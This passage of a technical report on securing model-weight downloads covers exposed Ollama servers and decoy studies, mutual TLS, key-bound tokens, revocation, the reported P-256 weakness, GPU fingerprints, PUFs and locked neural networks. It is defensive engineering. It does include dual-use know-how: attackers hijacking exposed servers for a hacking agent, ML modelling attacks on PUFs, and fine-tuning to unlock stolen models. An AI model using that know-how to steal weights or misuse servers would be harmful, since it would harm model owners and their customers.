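Other counts are far higher. Xu and colleagues scanned for Ollama every day for a year and found 16,059 open servers on the last day, 13 February 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found more than 25,000 open servers in April 2026. The estimate in the title of ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000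 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) comes from the security company Cyera.

These figures come from different methods, so they don't show that the number of open servers collapsed during 2026. A count of all addresses seen over a year will be much higher than a count for one day, since servers go offline and change addresses. Decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers, also inflate the totals. *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, excluded machines that offered suspiciously many services and counted about 10,600 Ollama services. Most of these counts fit a range of roughly 7,000 to 25,000 open servers at any one time.

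Broader surveys include other kinds of AI software. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. The largest group ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and as far as the count shows, these servers held no models of their own. Censys cautions that an exposed server is not necessarily vulnerable.

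Most of the open Ollama servers probably hold models that anyone can download for free. Ollama's public library is the usual source, and Xu and colleagues saw the same common models on new and old servers throughout the year. On 79% of the servers in Rapid7's scan, the model list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, so its weights are not on the exposed machine. Cornelißen reports that models listed in the scan under names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus" were probably small models that someone had renamed. Some servers may still hold valuable files. Oligo wrote in 2024 that many Ollama users run private models that are not in the public library, and a scan of names alone can't reliably identify them.

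Attackers seem more interested in using these servers than in copying their weights. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated programs that looked for servers and listed their models, but some visitors tried to misuse the model-management functions or install software that mines cryptocurrency. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, Markovic (2026) reports that attackers tried to use a decoy run by the security company Symantec to power a hacking agent. They had little reason to steal a free model, but running one takes expensive hardware, and an open server let them use someone else's.

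## Client certificates and tokens tied to a key

A tight access rule limits what a thief can do with the hospital's password, but a thief inside the hospital's network can still use the password to download the hospital's model. The company can prevent this by replacing the password with a private key. The hospital's server would sign fresh data with the key, and a digital certificate would link the matching public key to the hospital's name.

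### What a certificate contains

To get a certificate, the hospital's server generates a key pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority, the body whose signature makes certificates trusted. The server signs this request with the private key to show that it holds that key. The authority confirms by some other route, such as a call to a known contact, that the request came from the hospital. It then adds the hospital's name and some limits, signs the result and sends back the certificate. The private key never leaves the hospital's server. For a few known customers, the company can run the authority itself.

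Nearly all certificates on the internet follow a format called X.509. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) set out its fields and the rules for checking them in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, which engineers know as RFC 5280. The table shows how the main fields might look in the hospital's certificate.

| Field | Hospital's certificate | Purpose |
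|---|---|---|
| Version | 3 | Determines which fields may appear |
| Serial number | A number this authority uses only once | Lets the authority cancel this certificate later |
| Issuer | The company's customer authority | Shows whose key should verify the signature |
| Validity | 09:00 on 1 March to 09:00 on 2 March | Sets the start and end of its life |
| Subject and alternative names | server7.hospital.example | Names the key's holder |
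| Subject public key | The server's public key and its type | Lets others check the server's signatures |
| Key usage | Signatures, for logging in as a client | Keeps the key from serving other purposes |
| Basic constraints | Not an authority | Prevents the hospital from issuing certificates |
| Revocation address | Where to find the list of cancelled certificates | Lets the company's server check for cancellation |
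| Signature and its algorithm | The authority's signature over all of the above | Exposes any change |

Nothing in the certificate is secret, and the hospital can hand it to anyone.

### The chain to the authority

A certificate authority usually keeps its main key, the root key, offline and uses it only to sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign the customers' certificates. The company installs the root certificate on its download server in advance. When the hospital's server connects, it presents its own certificate and the intermediate's, and the company's server works through the chain up to the root:

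1. The public key in each certificate must verify the signature on the one below it.
2. The issuer named in each certificate must match the subject of the one above.
3. The current time must fall within each validity period.
4. The authority must not have revoked any of the certificates.
5. Every certificate above the hospital's must belong to an authority with the right to sign others.
6. The server must understand every extra field that the issuer marked "critical", and otherwise reject the certificate.

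Without the fifth check, the hospital could sign a certificate in the clinic's name, and the chain would look complete.

These checks show only that an authority the company trusts vouched for a name. The server must still confirm that the certificate is meant for client login and then look up the name in its access rules. The clinic's certificate passes the same six checks, so a server that ran only those checks would send the clinic the hospital's model.

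The result also depends on which roots the company installs. If it accepts every public authority that browsers trust, an error or break-in at any of them could produce a certificate in the hospital's name. Installing only its own root removes that risk, but the company then has to guard its own authority's keys. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) explains that on the web, a thief who steals a website's key can pose as that site, while one who steals an intermediate authority's key can sign certificates for any site. Garrett's example is the certificate company eMudhra. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) links to a notice about the compromise of private keys belonging to eight of eMudhra's intermediate authorities. For a company that installs only its own root, the theft of its authority's key would do the same damage as Storm-0558's theft of Microsoft's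 token-signing key.

### A mutual TLS connection, step by step

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. On an ordinary website only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too. Under version 1.3, which Rescorla (2018) specified in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the hospital's download would begin like this:

1. The hospital's server sends a random number and a temporary public key, which it made for this connection alone.
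2. The company's server replies with its own random number and temporary public key. Each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's public one, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who saw only the public keys can't feasibly compute it. Both sides encrypt everything from here on.
3. The company's server asks for a client certificate and lists the signature algorithms it accepts.
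4. It sends its own certificate, signs a hash of the conversation so far, and adds a check value that depends on the shared secret.
5. The hospital's server verifies all of this, so it knows that it has reached the company.
6. The hospital's server sends its certificate, its own signature over the conversation and its own check value.
7. The company's server checks the chain, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature. If everything matches, it accepts requests for files.

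The signature in the sixth step is

*s* = Sign(private key, padding ‖ label ‖ Hash(all messages so far)),

where ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end. The label is a fixed phrase that marks the signature as a client's, so nobody can pass off a server's signature as one.

A thief with a copy of the hospital's certificate can send it in the sixth step but can't compute *s* without the private key. An *s* recorded from an earlier connection won't work either, because the hash covers the random number and temporary key that the company's server has just generated.

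The hash also protects against an impostor who tricks the hospital's server into connecting to the wrong machine and passes its messages on to the company. If the two real servers share a secret, the impostor can't read or alter their conversation. To do that, the impostor has to hold a separate conversation with each server, using different temporary keys, and a signature from one conversation, unlike a password, is not valid in the other.

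The way a company deploys TLS can weaken this protection. In large services, a gateway often handles the TLS connection and forwards each request to a storage server with the client's name attached. The storage server must accept these names only from the gateway, and the gateway must remove any that arrive from outside. If either check is missing, an attacker may be able to impersonate a client by adding that client's name to a request.

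TLS 1.3 also lets a returning client skip the certificate step by using a secret from an earlier connection, for up to seven days. This saves time, but the server may keep serving a client whose certificate has expired unless it checks the date again. An open connection also stays open after the certificate expires unless the server closes it.

### Tokens that need a key

After the first check, the company may still want to issue a token for the remaining file requests. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to tie that token to a certificate. The hospital's server logs in to the authorisation server over mutual TLS. The authorisation server computes a hash of the client's certificate, called a thumbprint, and puts it in the token before signing it.

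When the token reaches a storage server over another mutual TLS connection, the storage server compares two values:

Hash(certificate used on this connection) = thumbprint in the token.

A thief who presents a copied token with a different certificate fails this comparison, and one who presents the hospital's certificate can't complete the connection. The method also works with a self-signed certificate, which no authority has vouched for, if the company has registered it in advance. A renewed certificate has a new thumbprint, so the hospital's server must fetch a new token after each renewal.

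Some programs, including many phone apps and web pages, can't easily use client certificates. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9449) describes another way to tie a token to a key. The token contains a thumbprint of the program's public key, and the program attaches a small signed proof to every request. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A storage server verifies the signature, compares the other details with the request, and confirms that the signing key matches the thumbprint.

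A captured proof works only with the token, address and request type it was made for, and only for a short time. To stop a thief from repeating a download within that time, the storage server must record the unique number in each proof and refuse repeats. It can also supply a number for the program to include in the next proof.

The table shows what different thefts from the hospital would let someone do while the token lasts.

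| What the thief has | Bearer token | Token tied to a certificate | Token with signed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Works anywhere | Useless | Useless |
| Copies of the token and the private key | Works anywhere | Works anywhere | Works anywhere |
| Control of the hospital's server, with the key locked in a chip | Works anywhere | Works through that server | Works through that server, and elsewhere with proofs signed in advance |

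If Hugging Face had tied each token to a key, the 1,681 working tokens that Lanyado found in public code would have been useless on their own. But programmers can leak keys too, and a key in an ordinary file is about as easy to copy as a token.

Locking the key in a chip prevents it from being copied, but an intruder who controls the hospital's server can still ask the chip to sign. With mutual TLS, each new connection needs a new signature, so the intruder has to stay on the server. With DPoP, the intruder can prepare proofs with future dates and use them from another machine. The storage server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a number it supplies, which can't be signed in advance. With either method, the intruder could wait for the next legitimate download and copy the weights from the hospital's disk.

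### Names for programs

The company's own programs need identities too. Its link service and billing system may run on the same machine, but only one of them should be able to read weights. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, gives each one an address-like name, such as spiffe://company.example/link-service, and places it in the alternative-name field of an X.509 certificate. The two programs can then authenticate with mutual TLS like any other client and server.

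Issuing these certificates automatically is difficult because a program seems to need one secret to prove that it should get another. SPIRE, a free implementation of SPIFFE, avoids this by running an agent on each machine. When a program requests a certificate, the agent gets details about the program from the operating system, such as which user account it runs under or which container it came from. If the details match an entry that an administrator has written, the program gets a key and a certificate. Engineers don't have to put a password in the program's files, where someone might publish it by accident. By default, SPIRE issues certificates that last an hour and renews them automatically.

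An intruder who takes over the operating system can give the agent false answers and obtain the certificate of any program on that machine. SPIFFE also defines a token format for cases where certificates are impractical, but these are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it.

### How long a stolen key works

The validity period limits the damage when nobody notices a theft. Suppose a certificate lasts for a time *L*, and a thief steals its private key at a moment *T* that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. The thief can use the key for the time that remains, *L* − *T*. The average value of *T* is *L*/2, so the expected exposure is

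E[*L* − *T*] = *L* − *L*/2 = *L*/2.

That comes to 12 hours for a one-day certificate and about six months for a one-year one.

As with tokens, expiry helps mainly against a slow thief. If the thief needs time *w* to find the key and work out what it gives access to, the chance that a certificate with lifetime *L* is still valid is 1 − *w*/*L*, or zero if *w* is longer than *L*. For a delay of one week, the chance is about 98% if the certificate lasts a year and zero if it lasts a day. A short lifetime also protects models the company releases later that the access rule would have let the hospital use.

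These figures assume that the theft doesn't carry over to the next certificate, but it can. If the hospital's server renews its certificate but keeps the same key pair, the stolen private key works with the new certificate too. An intruder who is still on the machine can steal each new key. If the authority accepts the current key as sufficient proof for issuing the next certificate, the thief can also keep renewing. The authority would then at least see one old certificate used to request certificates for two different new keys, and it could treat that as a sign of theft.

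Short-lived certificates require automatic renewal, and downloads stop if renewal fails for long enough. If the hospital's server renews a one-day certificate after 12 hours, the company has another 12 hours to repair a broken certificate authority before its customer loses access. Certificates for public websites are also getting shorter lives. In 2025, browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to reduce the maximum in stages, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and 47 in March 2029.

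### Revocation and its weaknesses

When somebody notices a theft, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Cooper and colleagues standardised a format for this, a signed list of revoked serial numbers that includes the date of the next list. A server that fetches the list once a day may accept a stolen key for nearly a day after the authority revokes the certificate. The server can instead use a protocol called OCSP to check each certificate with the authority as it arrives.

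With both methods, the server must decide whether to admit a client when its query gets no answer. If it does, an attacker can keep using a revoked certificate by blocking the query. If it refuses, an outage at the authority locks out every legitimate customer. Browsers have mostly allowed the connection. Let's Encrypt, a large public authority, closed its OCSP service in 2025, partly because each query revealed which site a person was visiting.

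People are also slow to revoke certificates. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, including its private keys. Owners of affected websites needed to replace their keys and revoke the old certificates. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, tracked certificates on a million popular sites and found that three weeks later, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Revocations also fell sharply at weekends. A one-day certificate would have expired long before then, although the owners would still have needed to fix the flaw and generate new keys.

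The company in the example has an easier task than the public web because it runs both the certificate authority and the download server. It can block the hospital's certificate on the download server within seconds of a phone call, without waiting for a revocation list. It also has to send the block to every storage server, cancel any tokens it issued based on the certificate, and close any open connections that use it.

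### Evidence from people logging in

Security keys provide the best evidence that key-bound login works in practice. These small devices hold a private key and use it to sign a random number from the website when their owner touches them. The signed data also includes the page address reported by the browser. If an employee logs in on a convincing fake page, the real site rejects the signature because it covers the fake page's address.

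*How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (Thomas and Moscicki, Google, 2019) describes a year-long study with researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego. Codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks on Google accounts and 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on the owner's phone blocked 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 90% of targeted attacks. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study, though this may be partly because people who choose security keys are probably more careful than average.

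A phishing campaign in July 2022 is a cleaner test, because careless people used the keys too. *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (Prince, Stinson-Diess and Zaman, 2022) describes how at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received, within a minute, text messages linking to a copy of its login page. Three of them typed in their passwords. The page immediately sent the passwords to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code, which the attackers could have used before it expired. Cloudflare's staff log in with security keys instead of codes, so the attackers couldn't get in even with working passwords. A very similar attack at about the same time succeeded against Twilio, a communications company.

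Google studied its account holders and Cloudflare described its staff. In both cases the attackers were trying to deceive a person, not a server like the hospital's, and neither case involved a model download. Mutual TLS also relies on a signature that an impostor can't pass on to the real site, and the results support that part of the design. But they don't measure how often intruders steal keys from servers, which is the more likely danger for the hospital.

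NIST reached a similar view of phishing in SP 800-63-4, the 2025 revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines, which defines three levels of assurance for logins. At the middle level, a service must offer at least one phishing-resistant method. At the highest, it must require one, with a private key that nobody can export from the device. Mutual TLS counts as phishing-resistant because the signature covers the connection. The guidelines set separate levels for services that accept a login performed elsewhere. At the highest of these, the user must present a signed message about the login and also prove possession of a key or similar authenticator. NIST wrote the guidelines for people using online services and set no requirements for machines that log in to other machines. The company can adopt the highest level for its download server, but the guidelines don't require it to.

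### If the signature algorithm fails

Every method above assumes that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. If that became possible for the hospital's type of key, anyone with a copy of the hospital's certificate could calculate the private key and log in. The authority's certificates would be an even better target, since its private key would let an attacker issue certificates in any customer's name.

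This concern stopped being remote on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. Both companies told the US government about the findings. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and their critical systems sooner.

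The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), NSA, and CISA had announced that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar account. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. The centre had learned of the discovery through classified channels and doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

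Outsiders trying to work out the rest suspect a weakness in 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, especially those on P-256, a standard curve often used for certificates because its keys are short and quick to use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes these curves but not RSA, an older type of key. He concluded that the curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred a larger curve, P-384, and long RSA keys. The agency might have published the same list without any new attack.

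Google's announcement a day later is harder to explain that way. From 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Garrett points out that Chrome will still trust authorities with 2048-bit RSA keys, even though standard estimates rate P-256 as stronger. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, notes that Google gave no reason for singling out P-256. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, with the caution that cryptographers do not define "broken" the way most people do. The evidence makes a weakness in P-256 likely, but nobody with official knowledge has confirmed it or published what resources an attack would need.

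The company should treat the encryption of its downloads as the more urgent problem. An attacker can forge a login only while the server still accepts the old type of key. But the temporary keys in the first two steps of a TLS connection often use elliptic curves too, and someone who recorded the hospital's download could break them later and recover the weights. Valsorda advises fixing this first, using connections that combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret. Software for this is already widespread. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of UK internet traffic uses post-quantum encryption.

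### Post-quantum certificates

Certificates are further behind. NIST standardised a post-quantum signature algorithm, ML-DSA, in 2024, but Valsorda says it is nowhere near as widely available as the new key exchange. Size is one obstacle for websites, because an ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and the start of each visit involves several signatures. Chrome's answer is the Merkle Tree Certificate. An authority signs a batch of certificates at once, and each website uses a short series of hashes to show that its certificate belongs to the batch. Google is working with authorities to make these available very early in 2027, and most other major browsers have announced support.

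The US government has also moved its deadline. In *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), issued before the December announcements, the White House tells US agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Johnson reports that the earlier federal target was 2035 and that NIST now plans to retire older algorithms faster. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

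The company doesn't have to wait for browsers, since it runs its own certificate authority and can agree on software with each customer. Valsorda recommends moving such private systems to ML-DSA, or to P-384 or 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap. ML-DSA adds a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to a 140-gigabyte download. Once the new certificates are issued, the download server also has to stop trusting every old P-256 authority, because an attacker could still get in with a certificate forged in the name of any that remain, even if every customer has switched.

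Keys inside chips are harder to replace. Garrett writes that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA, which signs much more slowly. If the hospital's server has such a chip, the hospital must choose between a possibly weak key in the chip, where it is hard to copy, and a strong key in an ordinary file. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, and would keep the key in the chip as long as breaking P-256 costs more than extracting the key.

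## Hardware fingerprints and models locked to one device

A key in a chip identifies the hospital's server only because somebody put the key there and enrolled it. A hardware fingerprint instead uses features the machine already has. The term covers three different things, and the table shows what an impostor would need in order to imitate each.

| Fingerprint | Examples | What an impostor has to reproduce |
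|---|---|---|
| Identifiers that software reads out | Serial number, network card address, GPU model name | The text |
| Measured behaviour | The time a chip takes to add numbers or reach its memory | The measurements, or a recording of them |
| Physical unclonable function (PUF) | A circuit whose response depends on tiny accidents of manufacture | The response to a challenge the server has just chosen |

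An identifier doesn't prove which machine is making a request, because the requester's own software reports it. This applies to both the serial number on the case and details read from the GPU (the chip that runs the model). Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever administers a machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters on its GPU. Identifiers are still useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a technician installing the model on the wrong server.

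### Recognising a GPU by its behaviour

A chip's behaviour depends on how the chip works, so it is harder to imitate than a line of text, but it may not identify one particular chip. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues counted the clock cycles that various Nvidia GPUs needed for a long series of additions, and wrote each count as five hexadecimal digits. An RTX 3090, a gaming card, and an RTX A6000, a workstation card, both gave 4b85a because they share a chip design. An A100, a data-centre GPU, gave 4b059. If the company relied on this count, any RTX 3090 could pass for any other.

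They also tried a hash of the tiny rounding errors that a GPU makes in a series of calculations. All GPUs of one model gave the same hash if they ran the same version of the AI software. A new version changed the hash, so the hospital's server might not be recognized after a routine update.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a finer measurement. A GPU contains many small processors (an RTX 5090 has 170), and some have a longer path to a given part of the memory than others. An ordinary program with no special rights on the machine can map the resulting delays by timing how long each processor takes to reach different parts of memory.

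Alpay and Alpay ran one RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and mapped its processors' timings about once a minute. A typical processor's timing varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and every map correlated with the first at 0.9997 or better. They also compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000. A classifier that used only the shape of each processor's timings, without their overall level, assigned all 358 processors to the correct card.

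The two cards behind that 100% score are different products, one with 170 processors and the other with 188, so counting processors would have been enough to tell them apart. Alpay and Alpay say they did not test two cards of the same model and rely on earlier studies for the claim that such cards can be distinguished. The company needs that comparison because an impostor can rent the same model of GPU that the hospital uses.

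The evidence better supports using the method to check a GPU's type. On a V100, an older chip, the processors formed no distinct groups. On an H200, they formed two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's memory took 31 extra cycles. On the newer B200, they formed two groups of 74. A cloud provider that billed for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have trouble producing the B200's pattern.

Alpay and Alpay also checked where the machine was. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, *c*, so if a reply takes a time *t* to come back, the machine can be no further away than

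*d* = ½ × *t* × ⅔*c*.

A reply within a millisecond has to come from within about 100 kilometres. A test using 168 public measuring stations placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. A coarser test of another machine, using 30 stations, ruled out nine of 11 decoys but accepted Reykjavik as well as the true site, Sofia. The machine's operator can't make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply is evidence that something nearby answered. A slow reply proves very little because the operator can delay it.

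Alpay and Alpay designed this for a customer who rents a GPU, doubts the provider and runs the timing program themselves. In a model download, the hospital's server would time itself and send the company the results, so an impostor with an old copy of the hospital's map could send that instead. The old copy would match as well as a new one, because a good fingerprint comes out the same every time. Alpay and Alpay protect the measurements with hashes, which show whether anyone has changed the numbers since but not which machine they came from. They describe their certificate as weaker than the signed device identity that some data-centre GPUs offer, and note that it can't prove what firmware a machine is running.

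Monfared and colleagues avoid recordings by asking the GPU to do fresh work. The checker sends a task that includes a new random number, verifies the answer and times it. They designed four kinds of task:

- hash puzzles that occupy many processors at once
- a calculation that has to proceed one step at a time
- the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in AI models
- a test of whether data is really in the GPU's own memory

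If the answer comes late, the GPU may be busy with something else or may have passed the task to another machine.

But Monfared and colleagues aim to measure how heavily somebody is using a GPU, for example to train a model in secret, not to identify the GPU. Any GPU of the same speed could pass the test, so the company would learn that a capable GPU had just answered, but not whose it was. They found that other work running at the same time measurably shifts the timings, but they present the results as statistical indicators rather than proofs and warn that the hash puzzles use considerable power.

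### Physical unclonable functions

A PUF can answer fresh challenges in a way that identifies one chip. In a common design, the challenge selects two paths through a circuit that are designed to be identical, and an electrical signal travels down both at once. Manufacturing leaves the paths very slightly different, so one signal arrives first, and the circuit outputs a 0 or a 1 depending on which. A series of these races gives a response of, say, 128 bits. Another chip made from the same plans gives a different response, and even the manufacturer can't choose what it will be.

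The company has to enrol the chip before the hospital receives it, by sending it several thousand random challenges and recording the responses. When the hospital's server later requests the model, the company's server sends an unused challenge, compares the response with the one on file, and deletes the pair so that nobody can replay it. Unlike a list of public keys, this database must be kept secret, because an intruder who read it could impersonate the hospital.

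#### How many wrong bits to allow

The same chip doesn't answer identically every time. Heat, voltage and age can tip a close race the other way, so the server has to accept a response with some wrong bits. Suppose that each of the 128 bits has a 5% chance of differing from the enrolled one on the true device and a 50% chance on any other device, and that the server accepts up to 20 differing bits. If the bits are independent, the number that differ follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 6.4 on the true device and 64 on another. The two error rates are

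P(false reject) = Σ (*k* = 21 to 128) C(128, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(128 − *k*) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

P(false accept) = Σ (*k* = 0 to 20) C(128, *k*) × 0.5^128 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶,

where C(128, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 128. The server would turn away the hospital about once in 620,000 attempts and admit some other chip about once in 2.3 quadrillion.

Real bits may not be independent, and then these figures are much too good. Suppose the bits come in groups of four that always change together, so that only 32 are independent. A limit of 20 differing bits then allows five differing groups, and the server would reject the true device about once in 220 attempts and accept a different device about once in 18,000. Even if the bits are independent, the server would reject an ageing chip about once in 62 attempts if its noise rose from 5% to 10%.

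#### Modelling attacks

An "unclonable" chip is one whose exact manufacturing variations nobody can reproduce in a second chip, but its responses may still be predictable. In a circuit based on races, each response depends roughly on the sum of a modest number of small delays. Someone who has seen enough challenges and responses can train a machine-learning program to estimate the combined effect of those delays and predict responses to new challenges. Researchers have published such attacks on many race-based designs, including some that combine several circuits to make prediction harder.

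The allowance for noise also helps the impostor. A program that gets 90% of the bits right makes as many errors as a true chip with 10% noise, so with a limit of 20 errors it would pass about 98% of the time. The company can reduce the risk by limiting how many responses outsiders see, for example by sending them only over an encrypted connection, but that doesn't help against an intruder on the hospital's server who can query the circuit at will. A better design keeps the responses inside the chip and uses them to make a key.

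#### Turning a noisy response into a key

A key must be identical every time, because a private key with one wrong bit produces signatures that fail. A simple way to correct the noise is a majority vote. At enrolment the chip picks a random 128-bit key, assigns 15 PUF bits to each key bit, and records whether each PUF bit agrees with its key bit. At the next start it reads the PUF again, uses the record to turn each PUF bit into a vote on its key bit, and takes the majority. With 5% noise, the majority has a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ of being wrong for each key bit, so the key fails about once in 43,000 starts. With five votes per bit instead of 15, it would fail about once in seven.

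The notes can be kept in ordinary storage because they record only whether two unknown bits agree. But if a PUF produces more 1s than 0s, the notes reveal part of the key, which is why practical designs use stronger methods. Once the chip has its key, it can sign random numbers like any other holder of a private key, and the company needs only the matching public key to check the signatures.

A chip can use its fast working memory, called SRAM, for this purpose and doesn't need a special circuit. Each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and manufacturing differences determine the value for most cells. According to Clifford and colleagues, earlier research found such a PUF in the memory of Nvidia GPUs, with more than 256 bits of unpredictable content. They estimate its error rate at 5%. This kind of PUF has only one response, its start-up pattern, so the pattern has to stay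 secret. If ordinary software can read it, an intruder needs to do so only once and can then use the copy anywhere.

### Models that need a secret to run

The checks described so far all happen before the server sends the model. A lock inside the model could still protect it afterwards, even if the server had sent it to an impostor or a technician had leaked it. The model would give correct answers only with a secret held by the authorised device. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, contrast this with watermarking, which hides a mark in a model so that its owner can later prove where a copy came from, but doesn't stop anyone from using the copy.

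The best-known design is the hardware-protected neural network, or HPNN, which Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes the result on. HPNN adds one secret bit *k* to some of the neurons, so that they calculate

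*z* = (−1)^*k* × (*w* · *x* + *b*).

If *k* is 1, the sign of the result flips. The owner trains the network with a chosen set of secret bits, so the weights work correctly only with those bits. The owner can then publish the weights, because only a chip that contains the secret can use them properly. Without the secret, accuracy dropped by 73.22 to 80.17% across several networks and tests.

The owner has to choose the secret before training, and training a 70-billion-weight model again for each customer would be far too expensive. But if every customer's chip holds the same secret, the hospital's copy of the model will also run on the clinic's chip. *RBNN* (2021) avoids this problem by using an SRAM PUF to provide a key unique to each device. The owner then issues each user a key that works only on that user's device. This also removes the need for secure key storage, which many cheaper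 devices lack.

Clifford and colleagues use a different method, which they call hard locking. They derive a key from a fingerprint of the device and use it to encrypt or shuffle the trained weights, without retraining the model. The device decrypts or unshuffles the weights in memory each time it loads the model.

*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents EdgePro, which protects a model with secret values for randomly chosen neurons (5% of each layer in the main experiments) and a secret scaling factor for each layer. The owner trains the network to answer correctly when the device sets those neurons to the secret values and to answer wrongly otherwise. The protected network takes 36.5% longer to run on average.

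In *AUTHNET*, Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) put the secret in the input. The user's software alters every image in a particular way before the network processes it, and a few neurons that otherwise show little activity respond to the change. In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) had tried a simpler version, M-LOCK, which uses a small pattern in the corner of each picture. They suggest that a deliberate scratch on a camera lens could supply the pattern and so tie the network to one camera. But anyone who sees a marked picture also sees the secret, so the pattern is much like a bearer credential.

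The table compares these four locks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The first three results are for versions of the same network, ResNet-18.

| Lock | Where the secret is | Accuracy with the secret | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard lock (Clifford and colleagues) | Fingerprint of the device | 95.4% | 10% |
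| EdgePro (Chen and colleagues) | Values of chosen neurons | 87.10% | 11.71% |
| AuthNet (Cai and colleagues) | Alteration of every input | 90.63% | 21.70% |
| M-LOCK (Ren and colleagues) | Pattern in every input | 89.47% | 10.20% |

The locks cost their rightful users little. EdgePro's network scored 87.28% before locking and AuthNet's 92.00%.

#### What fine-tuning recovers

A thief can try to repair a locked model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of data. How well this works varies a great deal between locks. In the original HPNN study, fine-tuning from a wrong secret took more computing than training a new network from scratch. EdgePro held up fairly well. After fine-tuning on two of the harder image collections, its accuracy without the secret was only about a quarter of what three rival locks allowed. Removing neurons weakened EdgePro's protection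 more in one case. When Chen and colleagues removed 60% of the neurons from a small network for reading handwritten digits, its accuracy without the secret rose from 11.10% to 62.33%, though the CIFAR-10 network never exceeded 22.53%.

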